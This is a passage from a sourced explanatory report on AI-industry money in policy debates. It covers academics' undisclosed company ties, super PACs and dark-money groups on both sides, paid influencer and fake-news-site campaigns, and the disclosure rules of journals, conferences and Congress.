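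Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", but their evidence shows only that the ties were undisclosed. Stoica's role at Databricks, for example, was public, since The Markup mentioned it when quoting him on SB 1047. Their claim that a policymaker might have read the article differently with the companies' names on it is better supported. They also compare quotations from the AI debate with old ones from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The wording is similar, but people who want more evidence tend to use similar words whether or not anyone is paying them.

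A later version, with 20 authors, appeared in a scientific journal on 31 July 2025, and its acknowledgements do name companies. Li is at World Labs, and Stoica is executive chairman of Databricks and Anyscale. Liang's entry includes Together AI and several other firms. Among the other authors, Sanjeev Arora works part-time for Meta, Yejin Choi is a consultant to the chip maker Nvidia, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar sits on the board of Inflection AI. Pineau and Varoquaux have no entries, but they may have changed jobs, so an investigator would have to check what each was doing that July before calling this an omission.

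The journal version also makes it hard to describe the group as opponents of regulation. It calls for governments to protect outside researchers who test major AI companies' models, and to require those companies to publish more about their safety practices. It also recalls how the tobacco industry exploited inconclusive studies, and cites the paper by Casper and colleagues. The 2024 omission still mattered, because readers of a political article lacked a fact that five of its authors could each have supplied in one line.

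### An op-ed and a start-up

Li also wrote an op-ed in *Fortune* in August 2024 against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz, which was fighting the bill, had invested in World Labs, a start-up Li cofounded. Critics complained that the op-ed didn't mention the investment.

Li's more direct interest in the bill was her own stake in World Labs as a founder. A law on AI development could affect the value of that stake, whoever the company's investors were. The complaint focused on a less direct interest, the investor's opposition to the bill, which matters because a founder has reasons to stay on good terms with a backer. But an investment in a company is not a fee for an article, and nothing in these facts suggests that the firm asked for the op-ed or saw it beforehand. Li's objection to the shutdown requirement also had merit, regardless of who had invested in World Labs.

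The tie was undisclosed only if *Fortune* mentioned it neither in the article nor in the note about the author, which an editor may have written. Websites change such notes, so anyone repeating the complaint should first check a copy of the page saved in August 2024.

### Universities in a lobbying group

The AI Alliance is a non-profit whose members include Meta, IBM, Intel and Oracle, as well as New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon and Yale's engineering school. In June 2025 the alliance wrote to the leaders of New York's legislature to oppose the RAISE Act, and introduced itself as representing the open-source AI community, including "academic experts" (AI Alliance, 2025).

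On 23 November the alliance began running advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Field put the cost at between $17,000 and $25,000 and found from Meta's public ad library that they may have reached more than two million people. In December Governor Hochul signed a version of the bill that was much friendlier to the companies and no longer banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The campaign is unlikely to have decided the outcome, because it was small and the alliance was only one of the bill's opponents.

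Field asked the universities whether they knew they had become part of the campaign. Only Northeastern answered, and it had given no comment by publication. The universities' silence doesn't show that they approved of the advertisements or paid for them, or that any of their professors shared the alliance's view. The membership was public all along, but the letter's claim to represent academic experts is doubtful, because a legislator could take it to mean that academics had examined the bill and disliked it.

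Several of the universities have ties to AI companies. For example, Dartmouth had just announced a partnership with Anthropic, and a Carnegie Mellon professor sits on OpenAI's board. Field doesn't name either company as an alliance member, so these ties aren't evidence of who was behind the advertisements.

### Ties among people who favour safety rules

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose campaigning arm promoted SB 1047. He also cofounded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Opponents of the bill argued that he stood to profit from it because it would have required outside audits. Hendrycks gave up his stake in the company while the bill was before the legislature, and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to do the same.

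Like Li, he had held a stake in a company that a bill might help or harm. Giving up the shares did more than disclosure could have, because he no longer stood to gain. It is also expensive, and a founder who runs the company can hardly be expected to do it.

The other case concerns the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess the technology for governments. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. After the investigation, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which is not an admission that the panel's findings were biased. The link is less direct than a company grant because it is with people who financed the companies, not with the companies themselves.

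The panel does not campaign for regulation, and its members hold different views. Yoshua Bengio, one of its two chairs, supported SB 1047. Another member, Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, told reporters in September 2026 that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Barral's employer is publicly known, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* page states that some members come from the private sector.

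In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the panel's first report names its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. But the report doesn't give the amounts or conditions of the funding, or include declarations of the panel members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture.

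*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) cites the same panel as a good example because the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interests before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary. Both accounts can be right, since the members told the UN about their interests but the report did not include this information. The way the panel was set up may be part of the reason. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the governments that created it could not agree on detailed principles and left open how it would set its rules of procedure. At the UN's climate panel, the rules of procedure cover conflicts of interest.

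Kahl is more concerned about Bengio's several roles in Britain, although most of the money there is public. Bengio sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the AI Security Institute with £27 million from government, industry and charitable partners. The fund awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. The government announced the project and told the House of Lords that the board has no part in choosing grants, but it did not answer a question about what interests board members had declared. Kahl presents these as questions for the institution and makes no allegation against Bengio.

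### How far the tobacco comparison holds

Parts of the tobacco pattern appear among academics who work on AI. Companies fund a good deal of university research, partly through centres and joint programmes. Academics with company ties have written about AI policy without naming the companies in the text. An industry group has claimed to speak for academic experts while opposing a safety bill.

The closest parallels to the paid economists come from other disputes over technology. Abdalla and Abdalla cite press investigations into academics who took positions that suited the industry, then received company funding, and then published more work taking similar positions without mentioning the funding. Google has said that its work with universities is unrelated to influencing policy, but a former employee of its policy and public relations department disputed this and described using a professor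 to influence policy. Leaked documents also show that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" on some subjects. This resembles the lawyers' clearance of the economists' drafts, though the scientists were Google employees.

None of the cases above includes a fee for each op-ed, a company editing an academic's testimony, or a ghost-written report. None includes a secret contract to criticise AI safety laws or a government testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart. But these cases came to light through web pages, disclosure statements and journalists' questions, which would be unlikely to reveal a secret contract. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies mean to influence academia, because litigation has not opened the companies' files as it did the cigarette makers'.

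## How AI industry money reaches commentators, think tanks and campaign groups

Political campaigning on AI, unlike any of the academic cases, includes fees for individual pieces of advocacy. In spring 2026, a marketing agency offered social media influencers $5,000 for a video warning their followers about Chinese AI. The agency was working for a non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

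To fund such a video, a donor gives to a political group, which hires an agency, which pays someone the audience already follows. How much of this an outsider can discover depends largely on the type of group. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on American elections but must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes their names. A 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit named after a section of the tax code, can campaign on issues without publicly naming its donors.

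| Payment | What an outsider can usually find out |
|---|---|
| Donor to super PAC | The donor's name |
| Donor to 501(c)(4) | Nothing, unless the donor or the group announces the gift |
| Super PAC to 501(c)(4) | The super PAC's donors, but not the 501(c)(4)'s other donors |
| 501(c)(4) to super PAC | The name of the 501(c)(4), but not of the people who funded it |
| Political group to agency | Sometimes the agency's name, but seldom what it did for the money |
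| Agency to speaker | Nothing, unless the speaker discloses it or someone leaks it |

Once money enters a 501(c)(4), the public usually can't see who donated it. The public may not see the group's name either, if an influencer labels a post as an advertisement without naming the sponsor.

### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future, a super PAC that began work in August 2025, backs candidates of both parties who favour light regulation of AI. By 29 October 2026 it had received about $125.8 million, according to the news site DeSmog's analysis of FEC filings, published in Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that fought SB 1047, gave $50 million, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million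 each.

Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) gives a lower figure than DeSmog, $50 million for Andreessen Horowitz and its founders combined. DeSmog's figures are more likely to be right because they add up to nearly the whole total, while the Reuters figure would leave $50 million unaccounted for. Anyone repeating either number should check the filings. On DeSmog's figures, about four-fifths of the money came from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders and one-fifth from the Brockmans, so the common label "OpenAI's super PAC" is misleading even if OpenAI's denials are set aside.

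In the first quarter of 2026, the group sent $5 million each to two affiliated super PACs and $3 million to a state committee in Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and who lost his race.

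A super PAC's donors are public, but the final recipients of its spending may not be. The super PAC Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article. A campaign-finance watchdog alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer Sledge's request for comment.

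Leading the Future also funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which campaigns for national AI rules that would replace state laws. In September and October 2026, Build American AI spent over $5 million on television advertisements in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. The Ohio advertisements praised data centres and endorsed no candidate. DeSmog could add up the spending because filings with the Federal Communications Commission identify who buys political airtime, but nobody files anything similar for an influencer's post.

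### The influencers

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, learned of the $5,000 offers when the agency, SM4, invited her to take part. She confirmed the details with several other creators and published the story in WIRED in May 2026. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, contains long passages of her story. The title overstates the evidence, since OpenAI denies funding the network.

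An SM4 employee told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to mention "why beating China is so important". Build American AI supplied first-person sample lines in which the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying to beat the United States in AI and worries that China could get her children's data. The lines did not mention regulation. They help the case against it only indirectly, because a voter who fears losing a race with China may be less willing to slow American companies down.

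The campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In the first, influencers posted about family life or organising their day and spoke well of American AI. In the second, influencers warned about China. Some creators turned the work down because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to put political messages into lifestyle videos.

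Lorenz described two posts from the first phase, both by influencers who write about motherhood or family life. One had 412,000 followers on Instagram. Both women labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither said that the advertiser was Build American AI, and neither replied to WIRED. A viewer would have known that someone had paid, but might have guessed that it was a company selling an app. The $5,000 offers belonged to the later phase, so it would be wrong to report that either woman received that sum. (Whether American law required them to name the advertiser is a separate question.)

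According to a briefing document from Build American AI, the group planned to expand beyond "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators to left-leaning political commentators, people in business and technology, and men who post about their lives. The Tobacco Institute had likewise wanted a local professor in every state, because readers trust someone who seems to be one of their own.

Another agency, Urban Legend, works mostly with right-wing influencers. In November 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that investigates AI companies, published the results of a search for Urban Legend's AI campaigns in its magazine, Model Republic. In the article, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share articles about AI.

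Dowdell examined the links in the influencers' posts. Each link sent readers almost instantly through an address at mycreator.studio, which recorded the influencer and the campaign, and then to the article. Many of the final web addresses contained a tag with the agency's name. An archived copy of Urban Legend's software from 2023 included the firm's contract terms, under which it pays creators for clicks or sign-ups. Dowdell found over 8,000 posts with these links. Most were unrelated to AI, but at least two dozen campaigns were about it.

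This is good evidence of who ran the campaigns, but it seldom identifies the client. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, though one was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI. Several campaigns served the chip maker Nvidia's interests by defending its chip sales to China, but Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, found no conclusive link between the campaigns and the company. Urban Legend declined to comment.

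Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. Many attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", so an influencer who criticises AI companies may still be taking money from someone with a stake in the industry.

### The reporter who did not exist

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which helped promote SB 53, received an e-mail from a reporter called Michael Chen. Chen wanted comments on an AI bill in Tennessee for a news site called The Wire by Acutus, but offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the e-mail to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who found no trace of a Michael Chen at Acutus.

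Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* investigates Acutus, a news site that had published 94 articles in less than four months without naming an editor or an author. When Johnston ran them through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, it classified 69 per cent as entirely written by AI and another 28 per cent as partly so. Such programs can be wrong, so the site's own code is better evidence. The code, which anyone could read in a browser, included a button for generating a draft and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask.

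The site also left its editorial records open to the public. After an operator had dealt with the first problem the software found in an article, clearing the rest took a median of 44 seconds. In 42 of the 94 cases, the operators published the article even though the software's final verdict was that it needed revision. At least one real expert, a professor at Harvard Business School, had given comments to Acutus believing that independent journalists produced it.

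Johnston had much less evidence about who was behind the site:

- Only four posts on X linked to Acutus. The president of a Republican public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs, had written one and shared another.
- Many articles suited clients of Novus, and one quoted the firm's president as an expert.
- The client list on Novus's website included Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future.
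- About 15 per cent of the articles were about AI, and they tended to repeat Leading the Future's arguments.

These facts suggest a connection but don't prove that Leading the Future ordered or paid for an article. A public relations firm may use the same website for several clients. Johnston wrote that the super PAC "appears" to fund the site, and his article includes no reply from Novus. He also had a personal stake, since he believed the same network had attacked him through an anonymous X account. A reader commented under the article that he should disclose who he was and who funded him, a disclosure that his targets also owed their readers.

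The best evidence came from Leading the Future's reply, quoted in Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. The super PAC said that a "third-party vendor" seemed to have used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. This confirmed that a contractor linked the super PAC to Acutus. Nothing Johnston found contradicts the super PAC's claim that no one there knew. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) points out that layers of agencies let everyone deny involvement, and that the denials may still be true.

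The link to OpenAI is weaker still. Landymore, writing for the technology site Futurism, called it circumstantial and got no answer from the company.

Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides of the debate. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posed as a campaigner against AI and posted violent imagery, including an assault rifle. In June, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind anonymous accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed. Fake supporters of regulation can damage real ones, so an investigator who looks only at accounts that criticise regulation could miss part of such an operation.

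### OpenAI's denials

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, OpenAI said that it had not donated to any super PAC, did not direct Leading the Future and had no visibility into its operations. It said the Brockmans had given in a personal capacity. It added that groups campaigning on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should not use "astroturfing", which means passing off a paid campaign as a popular movement.

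A month earlier, Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, had given a different account. He wrote to a reporter that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say". Both messages appear in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, made all the decisions. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

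Leamer may have been using the company's name loosely to mean Brockman. A text message is also much weaker evidence of a payment than a bank record or an FEC filing. But the denial about Build American AI doesn't rule out indirect funding. Leamer wrote that the super PAC Leading the Future funds his group, so the Brockmans' money may have reached it that way. The documents show that the Brockmans gave the super PAC $25 million, but not that OpenAI gave anything.

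Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, advised on setting up the super PAC Leading the Future. OpenAI says he has no current involvement. People in Washington seem to have had trouble telling the company and the super PAC apart. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Teddy Schleifer of the New York Times observed that when executives donate personally, their company can claim or disown the donations as it finds convenient.

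These groups' positions have also shifted. Leading the Future spent millions against Bores and then endorsed the RAISE Act, which Bores wrote. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, another state safety bill, shortly after OpenAI did. The American Innovators Network, a separate group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both measures. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that the Brockmans had withdrawn a pledge of another $25 million to Leading the Future. The group declined to comment.

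### A coalition for a law that OpenAI wanted

OpenAI funded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a campaign group in California. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, the dispute behind it began in 2025, when OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a bill to protect children who use chatbots. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Common Sense Media, a children's charity that had supported it, then proposed a ballot measure with similar rules, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. On 9 January 2026 the two announced that they would combine their proposals in a Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described it as the strongest measure of its kind in the country.

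OpenAI publicly supported the act and had pledged $10 million to promote it. But the San Francisco Standard found that the coalition did not mention the company on its website or in its e-mails asking child-safety groups to endorse its aims. According to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, the Standard reported that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and quoted an unnamed non-profit leader who called the e-mails "pretty misleading". OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions.

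Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that at least two organisations withdrew their support. The article's headline wrongly describes OpenAI as funding the groups' own work. Josh Golin, who runs the children's group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's role beforehand and declined to join. The software company Mysterium VPN, which retold the Standard's story on its blog, mentions that a flyer named OpenAI in small print. If so, anyone who read the whole flyer could have learned of the tie, which makes it harder to argue that the coalition concealed it.

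The coalition fits the definition of a front group because it presented itself as a community effort while a company paid for it. However, it campaigned for a law, so it was not a critic of regulation. Opponents considered the law too weak, and the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. A company can use a front group in this way to replace a rule it dislikes with a milder one.

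### Think tanks

Companies have long funded research institutes whose staff argue for light regulation, and newspapers can then quote those staff as independent experts. None of the reporters mentioned here documented a payment from an AI company to a think tank that opposes AI rules, although they were mostly investigating campaign groups.

Urban Legend's influencers promoted articles by writers connected to two non-profits. One campaign promoted "Woke AI Exposed", an article on the website of Consumers' Research. Others promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) with links to David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. Someone probably paid the influencers to share these articles, but it may not have been either non-profit. The campaigns also don't show who funds the two organisations.

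American think tanks are usually charities, and the public copies of their tax returns omit donors' names, so readers depend on what each institute chooses to publish. Some list their donors in an annual report, often grouped into broad bands by gift size, and others name nobody. Even a full list rarely connects a gift to a particular paper. A company's name on the list shows a tie to the institute, but the analyst who wrote against a bill may have been funded from a different budget and never dealt with the company. Institutes on every side of the debate leave such gaps, and the supporters of Brookings' article and RAND's interviews, for example, are unnamed.

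### Groups that want stronger rules

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), campaigns for AI safety rules and supports three super PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026). That total included $20 million from Anthropic, which gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) announced the second gift and stated that neither gift could go towards electing any candidate.

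The restriction on the first gift took longer to become public. Newspapers reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's money would pay for election advertisements, and neither the company nor Public First Action corrected them. Anthropic mentioned the restriction only when a reporter asked whether a government contractor could legally make such a donation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The misunderstanding probably helped Public First Action by making the group look better able to fight Leading the Future.

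By spring Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The non-profit's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, whose money could not be used for elections. Other donors must therefore have supplied the whole $5.5 million and paid for the advertisements, but the super PACs' filings do not name them. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors as a matter of policy.

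The restriction on Anthropic's gifts limits Public First Action's election spending less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for research and public education and spend more of its other income on elections. Public education can also resemble campaigning. In one "education" advertisement, Public First Action told New Jersey voters that their state needed leaders like a named congressman, and asked them to call him about AI safeguards.

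By spring, six supporters, including two Anthropic researchers, had donated directly to the super PACs, and their names are in the filings. The largest of these gifts, $500,000, came from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who said that passing money through a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave $1 million (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

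Critics of regulation were more open about election money than supporters of regulation, because Leading the Future's large donors gave to the super PAC under their own names. But readers may not recognise every name. Perplexity, an AI company that may not spend on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a separate entity called Perplex AI. Neither Build American AI nor Public First Action has to name its donors.

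Anthropic has a commercial interest in AI law, whichever side it takes. When it announced its first gift, it argued that good regulation would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself, and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. Those arguments are reasonable, but a large company can also gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, their executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The total combines money from both sides of the debate over regulation. It helps in judging the industry's political weight, but it would be a mistake to quote it as the amount spent against regulation.

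The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, pays for fellows who report on AI in established newsrooms. It also publishes Transformer, the source for much of what is known about both networks' donors. Tarbell's donors include charities concerned about the risks of AI. A grant from a charity is not a tie to an AI company, but readers of a fellow's article might still want to know about it. Tarbell says its donors have no say in what the journalists write. Transformer's articles about Public First Action are some evidence for this, since they embarrassed a group that many of those donors would probably support.

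### The arguments that recur

The paid messages about China resemble arguments that many unpaid people make. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to measure how often such arguments appear in news about AI policy. They define "capture" as the process by which public bodies come to serve the companies they are supposed to regulate. They used earlier research and news reports to list 27 ways this can happen, including lobbying, sponsoring research, hiring former officials and disregarding the law.

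They then applied the list to 100 news articles. They picked 25 at random from a pool of 100 that the team had collected. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two researchers read each article separately, noted any form of capture and any argument used to justify it, and then settled their disagreements together.

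They counted 249 instances of capture, and found that 49 of the articles contained arguments that seemed to justify it. These arguments fell into 11 groups. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in an AI race, were the third most common. The table shows the shares for four other groups, separately for each of the two samples.

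| Argument | All 100 articles | 25 from the team's collection | 75 from Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 16% | 24% | 13% |
| Rules are red tape | 15% | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness should come first | 12% | 24% | 8% |
| Rules are unclear or inconsistent | 7% | 12% | 5% |

Every argument was at least about twice as common in the articles the team had collected as in the Reuters articles, which is unsurprising because the team had been looking for stories about capture. The gap was especially wide for lobbying, which appeared in 40 per cent of the team's articles and 3 per cent of Reuters's. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news coverage, though they cover only one agency's reporting of a few busy periods.

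Deciding what counts as capture was also difficult. Before discussion, the two readers chose exactly the same labels for 21 of the 100 articles and had no label in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues published these figures, named the foundations that support their laboratory, and stated that the study cannot show whether any of the arguments changed a law.

They also did not check whether the people making the arguments had received money. Common slogans, like the quotations that Casper and colleagues compared, are poor evidence of a sponsor, but unusual wording is better. If several lifestyle influencers announced in the same week that they had "just learned" about China's plans for AI, it would be reasonable to ask each whether an agency had sent the line.

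## Working out what had to be disclosed

The two influencers who labelled their posts for Build American AI as advertisements, but did not name the group, may not have broken any rule. Most disclosure rules apply to a venue rather than a person. A professor may have to tell a journal about every consulting fee from the past three years but not have to tell a newspaper about any of them, so leaving the same fee out of both would break only the journal's rule.

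To report a breach, an investigator has to find the version of the venue's disclosure rule that applied at the time. Whether the author had to disclose the tie depends on the rule's scope and its look-back period, which is how many years of past ties an author must declare.

### How medicine and economics got their rules

According to the AAUP, the American professors' association, scientists at first reported their outside interests only to a university administrator, if at all. Public disclosure began with the journals. The *New England Journal of Medicine* started asking authors about their financial interests in 1984, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* followed in 1985. A study published in 2001 found that only 16 per cent of general science and medical journals had a policy on authors' financial interests. Brickley reports in *Journals 'Fess Up to Authors' Financial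 Conflicts* that, after critics wrote letters exposing authors with a financial stake in their subjects, *Nature* introduced its first policy in October 2001 and *Science* drew attention to the one it already had.

Campaigners then pressed for a common standard. More than two dozen scientists wrote to *Science*, *PNAS* and 200 other journals asking for stronger policies, according to *Scientists call on journals to disclose authors' conflicts of interest*, from the consumer group CSPI. CSPI also drafted a model policy covering payments of any size, including travel, over three years, according to Research Information's *New common policy for science journals*. In 2009 the leading medical journals adopted a shared form. It covered the previous three years and included the interests of spouses and of children under 18, according to The Scientist's *Med journals adopt disclosure rules*.

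All these rules depend on the author's honesty. The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 instead requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals. The government publishes these payments in a searchable register, Open Payments, which researchers use to check doctors' declarations. No similar register covers AI companies' payments to academics.

In *Inside Job* (2010), a documentary about the 2008 financial crisis, questions about paid work for financial firms embarrassed several prominent economists. From 2012 the American Economic Association required authors in its journals to name any interested party that had paid them $10,000 or more over three years. It also urged economists to follow the same principles in op-eds and testimony, but it can't enforce that.

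### Journals and their look-back periods

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) gives the look-back period for disclosures as three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. By those figures, a consultancy that ended four and a half years ago would have to be disclosed only in *Science*. It is safer to check the journal's own policy before relying on these numbers. In guidelines that *PNAS* had online in 2020, the 48-month limit applied to reviewers, who must not have collaborated with the authors in that time. Authors had to disclose anything that could reasonably be perceived as a competing interest, and the guidelines referred them to a separate policy for the details.

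Journals also count the years from different dates. Springer's *Competing Interests* requires authors to disclose interests going back three years from the start of the work, and older ones if they could reasonably be seen as influencing the article. According to ACNR's *Author Disclosure*, the medical journals' form sets a 36-month limit for most ties but no time limit for support of the article itself.

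The medical form explains that an author writing about high blood pressure must declare ties to every maker of blood-pressure drugs, even if the article mentions none of them. By the same reasoning, an author writing about safety audits for AI developers should declare ties to any developer the audits would affect. Springer's list of interests includes consulting fees, shares held by a spouse or child, and expenses for attending symposia. For doubtful cases, Springer suggests declaring anything that "could embarrass the author were it to become publicly known".

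Some disclosure duties don't involve money. Since February 2018 *Nature* has expected authors to declare unpaid membership of an advocacy or lobbying organisation and unpaid advisory positions in companies, according to The Publication Plan's *Nature journals ask for disclosure of non financial conflicts of interest* (2018). That applies to unpaid advisers both to an AI safety charity and to a start-up that the charity wants regulated.

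Most criticism of AI laws appears in opinion pieces, and journals have different disclosure rules for these. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* requires disclosure for manuscripts "of any type or format". PLOS's *Competing Interests* also covers non-research articles. Springer requires a statement for research and review articles, but whether comments and editorials need one depends on their content. An author who left a fee out of a comment piece may have believed in good faith that Springer's rule didn't require disclosure.

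Deliberately omitting a financial tie from the medical journals' disclosure form is misconduct under the ICMJE's rules, and PNAS warned that it might sanction authors. But these systems rely on authors to volunteer the information, so a journal may learn of an omission only when an outsider complains.

### Computer science conferences and preprints

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls the disclosure norms for industry funding in technology research lenient. AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and at least one major conference, NeurIPS, has a rule that is strict on paper. Its *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors to list third-party support for the work over the 36 months before submission, including donated hardware and cloud computing. They must also list outside financial relationships with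 any entity broadly relevant to the paper, "regardless of the amount of compensation". They would therefore have to disclose a $500 lecture fee from such an entity, which an economics journal would ignore. Authors add the statement only after the conference has accepted the paper, so it informs readers but not reviewers.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many conferences' papers, has a general policy that authors should note any support that might be viewed as influencing their work, for example in a footnote on the first page (ACM, 2019). If a reviewer finds an undisclosed conflict, the organisers may demand a correction or reject the paper, and after publication ACM may retract it. Most of the policy concerns relationships between reviewers and authors. Its two-year limit applies to those relationships, so it isn't a look-back period for company money.

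FAccT is an ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Its guide for the 2027 meeting, ACM FAccT (2026), requires every author to state whether they used generative AI in writing the paper, and the organisers may reject a paper without this statement. A statement of competing interests is optional under the guide, but ACM's general policy still applies to the conference, so an author can't use the guide to justify hiding a company's support. Earlier guidance, ACM FAccT's *Funding sources disclosure*, told authors to include grants, consulting fees and speaker fees from the previous 36 months. For a paper from an earlier year, the investigator needs that year's guide.

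Preprints are papers that authors post online before peer review. arXiv, the server that most AI researchers use, does not require a statement of interests, whereas the medical server medRxiv does. An AI preprint on arXiv can therefore omit the statement without breaking the server's rules, even if the journal that later publishes the paper requires one. Similarly, a 2024 online article calling for evidence-based AI policy named no companies among its authors' interests, but several authors named companies in the journal version a year later.

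### Newspapers, legislatures and regulators

No American law requires op-ed authors to disclose who pays them. Newspapers set their own policies, often in the contract or in a question from the editor, and only the newspaper can enforce them. An investigator should ask the opinion desk what it required at the time and what the author answered. For instance, no one can say whether Li's op-ed in *Fortune* broke a disclosure rule without knowing what *Fortune* asked for.

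A few professional bodies have disclosure rules that apply to their members across venues. Andy Shi of ProMarket, a competition-policy publication, interviewed law professors Magali Eben and Giorgio Monti about the disclosure policy of the Academic Society for Competition Law. The policy covers papers and talks, and the society's guidelines extend it to interviews and social media. Monti said members may take outside money and still speak at the society's events if they disclose it. The society cannot dictate journals' policies. Its review of competition law journals found that some had sophisticated policies and others had none. Very few of the countries in its survey had any disclosure rules for academics.

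Witnesses before US House committees fill in a "Truth in Testimony" form, which the committee publishes. Witnesses who do not represent a government must list federal grants, federal contracts and payments from foreign governments that relate to the hearing and date from the past 36 months. They must also state whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of an organisation with an interest in the subject. They do not otherwise have to disclose an ordinary fee from an American company. The Senate has no equivalent chamber-wide rule, so each committee decides what to require. The House adopts new rules every two years, so an investigator should check the version for the Congress in which the witness testified.

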